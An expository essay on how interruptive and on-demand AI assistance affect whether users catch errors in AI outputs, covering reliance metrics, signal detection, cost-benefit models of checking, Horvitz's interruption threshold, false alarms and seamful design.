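# Interruptive and on-demand AI assistance, and how each affects users' scrutiny of AI outputs

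## The two kinds of assistance and how scrutiny is measured

Some AI outputs are wrong, and the user is often the last person who can catch the mistake. Designers can support users with two kinds of assistance. Interruptive assistance is help, a warning or a question that the system presents without being asked, interrupting what the user is doing. On-demand assistance is help that appears only when the user asks for it. Both affect scrutiny, which means checking an AI output well enough to tell whether it is correct.

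Suppose a policy analyst has a forty-page report and a one-page summary of it drafted by an AI system. One sentence of the summary gives a figure for the wrong year. Under an interruptive design, a panel opens when she reaches that sentence and shows her page 12 of the report, where the figure comes from. She can close the panel and carry on. Under an on-demand design, every sentence has a "check" button beside it, and the same panel opens only if she presses the button for the faulty sentence.

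Both designs show the same information, but they differ in who must pick out the suspect sentence. The analyst has to doubt a sentence before she will press the button, and a fluent wrong sentence gives her little reason to doubt it. With the automatic panel, the software selects the sentence. Software that could reliably detect its own bad sentences could correct them, so the panel will also open on many good ones.

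### Three choices inside every design

The panel and the button differ only in who starts the exchange. Real designs usually differ in other ways too. The system could deliver an answer (the corrected figure), a warning (a yellow mark on the sentence) or a question ("which year does this figure refer to?"), and it may or may not let the user continue without responding. The analyst can ignore a yellow mark, but not a box that disables the send button until she types in a year.

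Familiar software already mixes these. A spell-checker's underline appears unprompted as a warning and lets the user keep working. A "delete permanently?" box also appears unprompted, but it presents a question and blocks everything else until the user answers. An "explain" button gives an answer when the user clicks it. Seamful design, which shows users selected points where a system's assumptions stop holding, is mainly a decision about what to deliver, and either the system or the user could start it.

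Two options for who starts, three for what arrives and two for blocking make twelve possible versions of the analyst's tool. Studies often compare versions that differ in several of these ways at once. If people catch more errors with a blocking question than with an optional explanation, the gain could come from the timing, the question or the blocking, and the comparison can't show which.

*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) is useful for its method, which varies who starts the assistance and keeps everything else the same. In the study, 66 people solved Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides blocking cars aside to let a red car out. In one condition, participants pressed a button to get help. In the other, help arrived automatically once they had been idle for a period they had set beforehand. In both conditions, a search algorithm took over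 the board and made the next few moves of the shortest solution, and the participant could stop it at any point. Time and help both cost money from a small budget. Performance was about the same in the two conditions, but participants with the timer thought better of the AI. The experiment can't show how well users catch errors, because the algorithm never made a mistake, and the timer is a fairly mild interruption, because users set it themselves.

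Who chooses the content of the help can also vary, even when the user always initiates it. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) describes a school physics experiment with two versions of on-demand help. In the first, students named the topic they were stuck on and chose the kind of help they wanted. In the second, they named only the topic or problem, and an algorithm chose the content. It gave a hint if they had flagged a single problem in a chapter, and concept explanations plus extra practice if they had flagged several related ones. Both versions count as on-demand, but students control much less in the second.

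### "On demand" means two opposite things

The phrase causes trouble for another reason. Some researchers use it for a design that adds effort, and others for one that removes it.

The effort-adding sense comes from work on AI-assisted decisions, where the AI's answer normally appears next to the question. Hiding that answer behind a click is a form of friction, meaning any deliberate addition of time or effort to an interaction. It can also act as a cognitive forcing function, a step in an interface that makes users think before they can see or accept an AI output. A 2021 experiment on such functions by Zana Buçinca and colleagues included a condition in which participants had to click to see the AI's answer. The hope is that people who have to ask for the answer will form their own view first.

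Students normally work alone or wait for a teacher. With on-demand help, an answer is always one click away, as it was in a randomised trial with chess-club players. *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026) cites concerns that easy access to AI answers leads learners to reflect less and regulate their own work less, which some researchers call "metacognitive laziness".

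A finding that on-demand help raised or lowered scrutiny is hard to interpret without knowing what the help replaced. An analyst whose tool used to show summaries automatically may read some of the report first if she now has to click a "summarise" button. An analyst who used to read every report may stop reading them once she has the same button.

On-demand designs also differ in what the user has to request. In the opening example, the AI's answer is already displayed and the user has to request the check, so doubting the answer takes extra effort. When the user has to request the answer itself, the extra effort comes before accepting it. The two designs probably push users in different directions.

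### Overreliance, underreliance and planted errors

Someone who rejects everything an AI system produces will never accept an error, and will have scrutinised nothing. For that reason a measure of scrutiny needs two error rates:

Overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

Underreliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

*Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, presents the same scheme as a two-by-two table, with right and wrong outputs in the rows and the user's acceptance or rejection in the columns. Both rates describe what people do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that overreliance is an act, such as merging insecure code that a model suggested, and that a person can do this without feeling particularly confident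 in the model.

Neither rate can be calculated unless someone knows which outputs are wrong, and in ordinary use nobody does. Errors may also be too rare to study. If a system is right 95% of the time, a participant who sees twenty outputs will encounter only one error on average. Researchers therefore plant errors. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and to estimate from photographs how many beans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice for each question and chose between them at random, so hard questions were no more likely than easy ones to come with bad advice.

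Employers could do something similar on the job. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) raises the possibility of making an AI system's advice better or worse than a person's own answer, to test for overreliance and underreliance.

Planting errors in AI advice can itself make participants more suspicious. They have good reason to be when half the advice is bad, but people in a hospital or law office where one output in fifty is bad will not learn the same suspicion. Bo and colleagues also note that people who know they are in an experiment may guess its purpose and take more care than usual. An overreliance rate from a planted-error study is best compared with the rates in that study's other conditions, and I would not use it to predict overreliance in a workplace.

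Passi and colleagues relay a more basic objection to the formulas from Fok and Weld, who imagine a person with 60% accuracy on some task and an AI with 99.999% accuracy. If the person is unsure and accepts an AI answer that turns out to be wrong, that counts as a failure under the formula, though accepting was plainly the sensible policy. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy by whether the user deferred where the AI could be expected to do better. The objection is sound for single cases, but the two rates remain informative across many cases, provided nobody treats zero overreliance as the goal regardless of the consequences.

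Counting is harder when the output is text. A summary can have eleven sound sentences and one bad one, and the analyst can keep some and rewrite others. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that accept-or-reject measures, which were developed for systems that output a single label, fail when users can rely on a word, a claim or the overall message of an answer, and when that reliance builds up over a long conversation. They propose measuring how much users edit a draft, or whether they open its sources. Researchers can also plant errors in individual claims, which gives them something to count, but this works only for errors they can define in advance.

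### Why acceptance, trust and time are weak substitutes

Many studies report how often users agree with the AI or switch to its answer. These rates are easier to collect than measures that separate good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that all claimed to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Eight reported agreement rates and eight reported switching rates. If agreement falls after a redesign, users could be catching more errors or rejecting more correct answers, and the rate doesn't show which. The review also found 13 studies that reported overreliance and only 8 that reported underreliance, which it says the field neglects. A design that just makes people less willing to accept AI advice will look good in a study that counts only overreliance.

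Trust questionnaires have a different weakness, which is that people accept advice for reasons other than believing it. Ibrahim and colleagues mention saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk, and describe the relationship between trust and reliance as non-linear. The analyst with ten minutes left before a meeting may send the summary despite distrusting it. Raees and Papangelis also point out that people can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

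Time spent looks like a more promising measure of scrutiny because checking a source takes time, but users can also spend time without checking. Bo and colleagues compared ordinary advice with three altered versions. One added a sentence reminding the reader to verify the information. Another highlighted the words that the model had generated with low probability. The third, called Implicit Answer, withheld the final answer, so participants had to work it out from the reasoning or finish the sum themselves. Participants took much longer with Implicit Answer, nearly doubling the relative time on the jar task. The reminder took hardly any longer than ordinary advice, yet it was the only version that significantly improved the researchers' overall measure of appropriate reliance in either task, which it did on the LSAT questions.

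Self-rated confidence was no better a guide. On the LSAT questions, participants' confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice.

### One hundred cases under two designs

Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two groups of users work through all 100, one with design A and the other with design B. These numbers are invented to illustrate the difficulty of measuring scrutiny. Assume that users who reject wrong advice reach the correct answer, and that users who reject correct advice reach a wrong one.

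| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Overreliance | 14/20 = 70% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Underreliance | 4/80 = 5% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Correct final decisions | 76 + 6 = 82 | 64 + 12 = 76 |

B's users make more mistakes overall than A's users, accepting six fewer wrong outputs but rejecting twelve more correct ones. They even score lower than someone who accepted everything without reading it, who would score 80. In a study that measured only overreliance, B would still look like a large success, with a rate 30 percentage points lower than A's.

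Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with problems such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen, offers a way to describe changes in users' scrutiny. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Each output gives the user some impression of how sound it is, and the user accepts any output that seems sounder than a personal cutoff. Right outputs seem sounder on average than wrong ones, but the impressions overlap. The user can become more or less wary of all outputs by moving the cutoff, or can find better evidence, which reduces the overlap.

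The distance between the two sets is the user's sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime":

d' = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 95% becomes 1.64. For design A, d' is z(0.95) − z(0.70), or about 1.12. For design B it is z(0.80) − z(0.40), or about 1.09. A companion figure, the response bias c, gives the cutoff:

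c = −½ [z(share of right outputs accepted) + z(share of wrong outputs accepted)]

A negative c means that users lean towards accepting the AI's outputs. It was about −1.08 under A and −0.29 under B. B's users were warier, but no better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

A third group would show better scrutiny if it accepted 76 of the right outputs, as A's users did, and only 8 of the wrong ones, as B's did. Its d' would be about 1.90, and 88 of its 100 decisions would be correct. Users would need more than a general reluctance to accept outputs to reach that result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists things that stop people from noticing the relevant cue, including poor interfaces, badly placed information and too little time. Telling the analyst to be careful would not help with any of these,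 but showing her page 12 at the right moment might help with all of them.

d' does depend on a model. It assumes that the impressions follow bell curves of equal spread, and a single pair of acceptance rates per design cannot test that. Simpler measures disagree with it here. The gap between the two acceptance rates widens from 25 points under A to 40 under B, and the ratio that Bo and colleagues use, the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad, rises from 1.36 to 2.0. The trouble with the ratio is that it can reward refusal. Users with a d' of 1.1 who grew so wary that they accepted only half of the right outputs would accept about 14% of the wrong ones. Their ratio would climb to 3.7 while their correct decisions fell to about 57 in 100. It seems safest to report both acceptance rates and let readers compute what they like.

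Bo and colleagues found a pattern close to the invented example in their jar task. Counting any movement towards the advice as reliance, they found that withholding the final sum (Implicit Answer) cut overreliance from 85% to 57% but raised underreliance from 9% to 33%. They do not report d', but their figures imply about 0.30 with plain advice and 0.26 with Implicit Answer. On the LSAT questions, participants who saw the reminder to verify did better. They followed bad advice less often (44% against 56%) and good advice slightly more often (71% against 66%), which implies a d' of roughly 0.70 with the reminder and 0.26 without it. These values are rough because each participant answered only two questions of each type.

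### When wariness pays, and which cases to count

Design B can still be the better choice in some settings. If each design's acceptance rates stay the same and only the AI's accuracy changes, B's users make more correct decisions than A's when the AI is right less than two thirds of the time. With an AI that is right half the time, A's users would get about 62 decisions in 100 correct and B's would get 70. A study that plants errors in half of its outputs and reports only accuracy will therefore make any design that makes people wary look better than it would with a more accurate AI. The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At 80% accuracy, B's users accept six fewer errors than A's but make twelve more needless rejections, so B is better if an accepted error does more than twice the harm of a needless rejection. That could easily be true for a drug dose. For the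 analyst's summary, a needless rejection might only mean that she spends a few minutes with the report and then restores the sentence, in which case the assumption that rejecting right advice leaves her wrong would fail.

The remaining choice is which cases to include in the denominator. The example counts every output. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's own first answer already matches the AI's, nobody can infer whether they relied on it. Many researchers therefore record a first answer and count only the cases where it differs from the AI's. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten counted every output, ten counted only disagreements, and two used another scheme based on the AI's influence on the final decision.

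Measured scrutiny can change drastically depending on which cases are counted. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was correct and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was incorrect. When only disagreements are counted, then, underreliance is 66% and overreliance is 20%. If every output is counted instead, and people are assumed to keep an answer the AI agrees with, as in the paper's model, underreliance falls to 18% and overreliance rises to roughly 55%, so users who seemed stubborn now seem credulous. Overreliance rises because the person and the AI made the same mistake in about 10 of every 100 cases,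 and these now count as accepted errors.

Both counts describe the same people making the same decisions. Counting only disagreements isolates how users respond to advice, which is what a designer of prompts wants to know. Counting every output shows how many of the AI's errors end up in the final decision, including those the user would have made alone. A hospital would probably care more about that total.

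## What theory predicts about when interrupting people makes them check

People may accept a wrong AI output out of habit, or because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. The two explanations lead to different advice for designers. Suppose an analyst accepts a wrong figure in an AI summary of a forty-page report. If she skimmed past it out of habit, she needs something to interrupt her, but if she decided that looking for the figure in the report would take too long, she needs a quicker way to find it.

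### Acceptance as a habit

Dual-process theory divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, effortful kind (System 2). In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) apply the theory to AI advice. They argue that people seldom analyse each recommendation, and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence and follow a rule of thumb about when to accept its suggestions. An analyst who found the AI's last thirty summaries accurate will probably accept the thirty-first without checking it.

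That would explain why adding explanations to AI advice has often failed to reduce overreliance. Someone working from a rule of thumb may take the mere presence of an explanation as another sign of the AI's competence, instead of reading it and noticing faulty reasoning as designers expected. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva similarly says in *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, that explanations often create "an illusion of understanding".

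The proposed remedy comes from medicine. Doctors who misdiagnose often have the knowledge they need but put it together badly. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs make them think again at the moment of decision, and Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that such steps improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. They suggest three equivalents for AI advice. A system can make people answer before they see its suggestion, so that the suggestion doesn't anchor them. It can delay the suggestion. Or it can hide the suggestion until they ask for it, which also avoids the resistance that unsolicited advice sometimes provokes. This last option is an on-demand design, so dual-process theory favours any step that breaks the habit, whether the system or the user starts the exchange.

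A pause gives people a chance to think, but they may think about something unrelated. It also doesn't show them where the error is. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers in food science, criticizes cognitive forcing functions for this reason, saying that they encourage reflection without locating the failure.

### Acceptance as a choice

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice that people may make without noticing. A user can solve the task alone, verify the AI's answer, or accept it with almost no effort. People weigh the effort against the reward. Few, for instance, send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss. On this account, explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because reading one took about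 as much work as doing the task.

In a test of the idea, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and the route passed through a wall when the AI was wrong. On small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares), the highlighting made no clear difference to overreliance. On large ones (50 by 50), where solving the maze alone is laborious, it reduced overreliance. Writing the same route out as a list of directions did not reduce overreliance, but raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze did.

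Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected highlighting to help on medium mazes too, and they suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough. That may be right, but unless someone measures effort separately, it is easy to reconcile the account with a failed prediction. In their last study, they tried to measure it by asking participants how much pay they would give up to have the highlighted route. Participants valued it about 17 credits (out of 100) more on medium mazes than on small ones, although it hadn't reduced overreliance on either. People can evidently value a feature for saving them effort without using it to catch more errors.

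The mazes also favour the theory, because anyone who looks can see the mistake when a line crosses a wall, and few real explanations make mistakes so visible. In an extreme version, the line turned blue after crossing the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People can spot a blue line without analysis, so that result fits the dual-process account equally well.

Both accounts assume that people dislike mental effort. Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to Communications of the ACM.

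### The rule for checking

The cost-benefit account can be written as a rule. People should check an output when

chance of error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose the analyst loses 50 points for each uncaught error and 2 points for each check, and checking a wrong output reveals the mistake 60% of the time. If one output in ten is wrong, a check saves her 0.10 × 0.60 × 50 = 3 points on average, which is more than the 2 she loses by checking. If one in twenty is wrong, a check saves her only 1.5 points, so she does better not to check. She breaks even at an error rate of 2 ÷ (0.60 × 50), or about 6.7%.

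People should therefore check a more accurate AI less often, and it isn't careless to do so. But a designer can make checking worthwhile again at a 5% error rate, either by reducing the points lost per check from 2 to 1, or by keeping the loss at 2 and helping people catch 90% of the errors when they check.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who follow a similar rule. They choose whether to solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or verify it, and their gain from catching a wrong answer depends partly on whether they can then produce a right one. If the analyst can fix only half of the errors she spots, and an unfixed error does as much harm as a missed one, her gain from checking at a 10% error rate drops from 3 to 1.5 and checking is no longer worthwhile.

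Whether users check an output depends on how often they believe the AI is wrong. In the simulation, users learn for certain whether the AI was right only when they verify, and otherwise receive a weaker signal that is biased in the AI's favour. Someone who believes that 5% of outputs are wrong, when the true figure is 10%, won't check and so will gather little evidence that she should. When Biswas let simulated users see their peers accepting answers unchecked, the model's measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51 in one set of runs. The simulation shows only that this self-reinforcing overreliance follows from its assumptions, but the assumption about learning seems plausible for work where errors are discovered late or never.

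### A forced pause and a cheaper check

If the analyst's tool disabled the send button for thirty seconds and changed nothing else, she should catch more errors on the dual-process account, because the delay breaks her routine. On the cost-benefit account, the result depends on how the delay changes the time and effort involved. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest in one place that forcing functions make it harder to rely on the AI, and in another that they make the task harder. Neither description quite fits a delay she has to sit through whether or not she checks. If she can do nothing else while she waits, a check that fits within the thirty seconds takes almost no extra time. But if she can answer email, she will do that instead, because checking still takes as much time from her other work as it did before.

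If the tool instead had no delay but opened the right page of the report with one click, the cost-benefit account would predict more checks, particularly of important figures. The dual-process account would predict few additional checks, because someone who feels no doubt never considers how much effort checking would take.

Published evidence is mixed on whether people check more when checking is easier. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a finding that people rely on an AI more when its output takes more effort to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) argues that links to sources make checking easier, whereas explanations may only make an answer feel complete. But *VArify* warns that "evidence availability does not ensure scrutiny", and *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots,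 supports this. Some participants who trusted the chatbot accepted its answers even though they had fact-checking tools available. Others asked the same chatbot to check its own answers.

The cost-benefit account is consistent with both kinds of behaviour. Users with high trust think an error is unlikely, and asking the same chatbot again takes little effort but probably catches few errors. To test the account properly, researchers would have to measure how likely users think an error is and how much effort checking takes them, instead of inferring both from whether they checked.

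### Horvitz's threshold for interrupting

A system that interrupts also needs a rule for when to do it. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave one for software that offers help unasked. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked a question or opened the calendar.

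The program can act or stay silent, and the user may or may not need the help, which makes four outcomes. Let p be the probability that the user needs help. Let B be the benefit of a needed interruption, compared with silence, and C the cost of a needless one. Interrupting pays when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + C) > C, so the system should interrupt when

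p > C ÷ (B + C)

The rule also applies to error checking if "needing help" means that the output is wrong. With the same numbers for the analyst, and assuming she checks every time the panel opens, she gains 0.60 × 50 − 2 = 28 points when the output is wrong and loses 2 when it is right. The threshold probability of error is therefore 2 ÷ 30, or 6.7%, the same as her break-even rate for checking unprompted.

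An interruption also breaks her concentration. If we count that as a loss of 1 point each time, B falls to 27, C rises to 3 and the threshold becomes 10%. If she is deep in a calculation and the loss is 6 points, the threshold is about 27%. Horvitz likewise argues that the more absorbed users are in another task, the higher the system's threshold for acting should be. He also found that people wanted more time with a long email than with a short one before they accepted calendar help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with longer emails.

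Asking a question first usually annoys the user less than an unwanted action but helps less than a wanted one. Horvitz therefore derives two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. In the analyst's tool, a yellow mark could be the middle option. If a mark gains her 12 points when the output is wrong and loses her 0.5 when it is right, it is better than showing nothing once the chance of error passes 4%, and the panel is better than the mark above about 14%.

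People know whether they wanted their calendar, and LookOut kept learning from whether they opened it. The analogy with the check panel is limited because an analyst who closes the panel may have seen that the sentence was right, or may not have looked. Software that learned from her dismissals would learn her habits as well as her judgements.

### False alarms and habituation

Rare errors are hard to flag without flagging many correct outputs too. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones, it flags 40 wrong outputs and 190 correct ones.

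| | Wrong outputs | Right outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 flags, or 17%, are correct, because there are nineteen right outputs for every wrong one. With the same detector, half of the flags would be correct if the AI were wrong 20% of the time, and about 4% if it were wrong 1% of the time. As an AI system improves, a larger share of the flags its users see will be false alarms unless the detector improves as well.

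These flags are still worth having for someone who acts on them, since 17% is above the 10% threshold. If the analyst checked all 230 flagged outputs, she would catch 24 errors, gaining 1,200 points and losing 690 to effort and interrupted concentration. If she checked all 1,000 outputs without any flags, she would catch 30 errors, gaining 1,500 points but losing 2,000.

About nine in ten of her checks would turn up nothing, including those where she misses a real error. Under either account, this could lead to habituation, the weakening of a person's response to a repeated prompt. On the dual-process account, closing the panel becomes automatic with repetition, until she closes it before reading the sentence. On the cost-benefit account, she lowers her estimate of the chance that a flag means an error. She may lower it too far, since about a third of users would find nothing in their first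 ten checks. A user who then decides that the flags are worthless will stop checking, so she will never see evidence that they are useful.

Suppose she checks one flag in four. She then catches 6 errors, worth 300 points, but loses 230 points to the interruptions and 115 to the checks, so she would be better off without the panel. A designer who assumes that everyone responds to prompts will set the threshold too low. Designers need usage records to find out how often people dismiss them. Blocking the send button until she types in a year doesn't solve the problem, because she can type any year without checking.

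A stricter detector might do better. If it flagged half of the wrong outputs and 3% of the right ones, it would raise about 54 flags, nearly half of them on wrong outputs. If she checked them all, she would catch 15 errors, fewer than 24 but more than 6.

### Knowing when to ask

With an on-demand check, the user's own doubt triggers the check instead of a detector. Luo and colleagues point out that users also have to interrupt their work to ask. Knowing when to ask takes metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, as when a reader notices that they haven't understood a paragraph (monitoring) and rereads it (control). *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* likewise describes deciding when and how thoroughly to check as a metacognitive demand that AI tools place on users.

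Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues, in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, distinguish two qualities of confidence. Calibration is how well a person's overall confidence matches their overall accuracy. Resolution is how well their confidence separates the cases they get right from the cases they get wrong. On-demand checking depends on resolution, because the person has to choose which outputs to check. Suppose the analyst is 95% confident in every output of a system that is right 95% of the time. Her confidence matches the system's record perfectly, but it doesn't help her choose which outputs to check. If she pressed the button on 100 outputs, about 5 would be wrong, the same as if she had chosen them at random.

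AI output may give people misleading cues about when to doubt it. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged answers as more correct simply because they appeared sooner after the problem. AI systems produce long, fluent text quickly whether or not it is true, and the researchers suggest that this could inflate users' confidence in the text and in their own ability to judge it. Effort can also discourage checking. As reasoning problems took longer, people settled for answers they were less sure of, even when they could have said "I don't know". The analyst might therefore doubt a long summary and still not press the button. Much of this evidence comes from experiments without generative AI, and Tankelevitch and colleagues call for studies that test these effects with it.

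Self-confidence also affects who asks for assistance. People who doubt their abilities use more reminders and look more things up, even when researchers account for their actual performance. So the users who press a check button most may not be the ones who accept the most errors.

Automatic prompts save users from having to decide when to ask, but they also interrupt, and some programmers turn off automatic code suggestions for that reason. Whether automatic or on-demand assistance catches more errors depends largely on whether the software's flags or the user's doubts are better at picking out wrong outputs. In the example, the 230 flagged outputs include 40 of the wrong ones. A user whose doubts didn't distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones would check about 12 wrong outputs in the same number of checks.

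### Predictions that data could test

| Change to the tool | If people accept from habit | If people accept by choice |
|---|---|---|
| An unavoidable pause with no new information | They accept fewer errors | No change, unless the pause makes checking cheaper |
| The source one click away, with no interruption | Little change | They check more, mostly where errors are costly |
| A larger reward for accuracy | Little change until something breaks the habit | They check more straight away |
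| Flags that become more accurate after a bad start | They go on dismissing them | They respond more as they notice the improvement |

An experiment could test the effect of a pause by randomly assigning people to wait with the source either open or locked. If the delay helps only when people can use it to check, that supports the cost-benefit account. The researchers would need to report underreliance as well as overreliance.

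In the maze study, participants relied less on wrong suggestions in the half of the session that paid 50 cents a maze, as the cost-benefit account predicts. But they had used the AI for only minutes, and a habit formed over months of office work may be harder to change with rewards.

Both accounts may also be right at different times. Someone could find a worthwhile amount of checking by trial and error, then keep to it out of habit after conditions have changed. Records from a period when a tool's accuracy or its flags changed would therefore be more informative than records from a stable period. They would need to include which flags were correct and whether users opened the source. Even then, people who had stopped looking at the flags couldn't notice an improvement in them, so researchers would have to tell some users about it and compare them with users who weren't told.

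## Seamful design: showing users where a system's assumptions fail

The analyst's tool flagged sentences that a detector guessed were wrong, but sometimes the people who build a tool know something more specific. Suppose they expected reports of no more than thirty pages, the software ignores everything after page 30, and the analyst's report has forty. If a notice said that the summary leaves out pages 31 to 40, she would know to read those pages herself, even though the notice wouldn't identify a bad sentence. This gap between the report length the designers expected and the length of her report is a seam, and seamful design means choosing which seams to show.

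### Beautiful seams and the Wi-Fi map

Seamful design comes from ubiquitous computing, the study of computers built into everyday surroundings. Mark Weiser, of the Xerox PARC research centre, wrote that a good tool is invisible because people attend to the task rather than the tool. Chalmers and MacColl, in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, describe how companies and research funders turned this into a demand for seamless integration, with all devices working together as one system. Weiser himself thought seamlessness was a misguided goal. In talks in 1994 and 1995, he argued that making things seamless amounts to making them all the same, and he recommended systems with "beautiful seams". In one of his examples, a paint program was joined to a text editor so that a user could brush letters onto the page, search and replace them as text, then paint over the result, with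 each program keeping its own strengths.

Weiser's seams were joins between tools. Chalmers and MacColl, computer scientists at the University of Glasgow, applied the idea to the weaknesses of sensors and networks. They had built a system that let three people tour an exhibition together, one in person with a handheld computer, one in virtual reality and one on a web page. Each could see the others' positions on a map. Ultrasonic sensing located the in-person visitor to within about 0.5 metres half of the time and within 1.8 metres 95% of the time, but the map always showed an exact position. The visitor sometimes seemed to jump two metres, which made it harder for the group to establish what they were all looking at. The researchers concluded that they had been "excessively seamless", and that a blurred patch might have been more useful than a sharp point.

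They also planned maps of estimated signal strength, and a map of Wi-Fi coverage has since become the standard example of seamful design. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) describes one for a home. Without the map, people reasonably expect a connection in every room and may discover a dead zone only when a video call drops. With it, they can plan to take calls elsewhere, though the coverage itself is no better.

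Chalmers and MacColl list four ways to present uncertain information, which they credit to their colleague Steve Benford. A pessimistic display shows only what is known to be correct, and an optimistic one shows everything as if it were correct. A cautious display shows the uncertainty, and an opportunistic one exploits it, for example with something discordant that makes people pause. An AI summary in uniformly confident prose is optimistic. Marking a doubtful sentence in yellow makes the display more cautious.

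### Every system hides something

In a 2019 review of this literature, Inman and Ribes objected to treating seamful and seamless design as rivals. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that no system reveals everything, so designers always have to decide which boundaries to reveal and which to hide. Their phrase for this, quoted in *Undoing Seamlessness* (2022), is "strategic revelation and concealment".

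Chalmers and MacColl give the example of a mobile phone, which displays its signal strength as a row of bars but hides the moment when one network cell hands it over to the next. Some phones let owners turn on a display of the current cell. The same phone is therefore seamful about signal strength and, by default, seamless about cells. Chalmers and MacColl never claimed that seamlessness was always bad, so the objection applies less to them than to anyone who thinks hiding something is always a fault.

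Designers therefore need a rule for what to reveal. Lincroft and colleagues cite Chalmers and Galani's rule that designers should reveal a seam when the user's task is to understand or change the mechanism beneath it, and should do so in a form that is robust, simple and easy to manipulate. The analyst can act on the notice about pages 31 to 40, but she could do nothing with a notice that the software divides her report into blocks before processing it, even if that notice were equally true.

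### From hidden algorithms to Seamful XAI

The first attempts to apply seamful design to algorithms dealt with a basic seam, the presence of the algorithm itself. *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (Eiband, Völkel and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which 62.5% of participants didn't know that software selected the posts in their Facebook feed. They had assumed that friends and family were hiding posts from them. *Embracing Seamfulness and Uncertainty in Designing around Hidden Algorithms* (Eslami and Karahalios, 2019) proposes building seams into such interfaces so that people actively engage with the algorithm and gain some understanding of it.

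*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a procedure for AI systems in general. XAI, or explainable AI, is a field that tries to make the reasons for an AI system's outputs understandable. The paper defines a seam as a mismatch between the assumptions people make when they design and develop an AI system and the reality of its use. For example, a hospital in South Asia might use a system trained on North American data. A typical XAI explanation lists the inputs that counted most towards a decision, which helps explain why the system decided as it did. Information about a seam helps explain why the system could not take something into account.

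In the first of their procedure's three steps, a team asks what could go wrong in use and names several breakdowns. The team considers people with different levels of experience and different working conditions to avoid planning only for an ideal user.

In the second step, the team works back from each breakdown to its possible causes by asking how they could make it happen. Ehsan and colleagues borrowed this approach from engineers in fields such as nuclear power, who deliberately design a failure to find its causes. The team then goes through six stages of the system's life: collecting data, training the model, testing it, entering data in use, using the outputs, and updating the system. At each stage, they look for an assumption that could lead to the breakdown. They record the seam as a difference between what the designers expected and what happens in practice.

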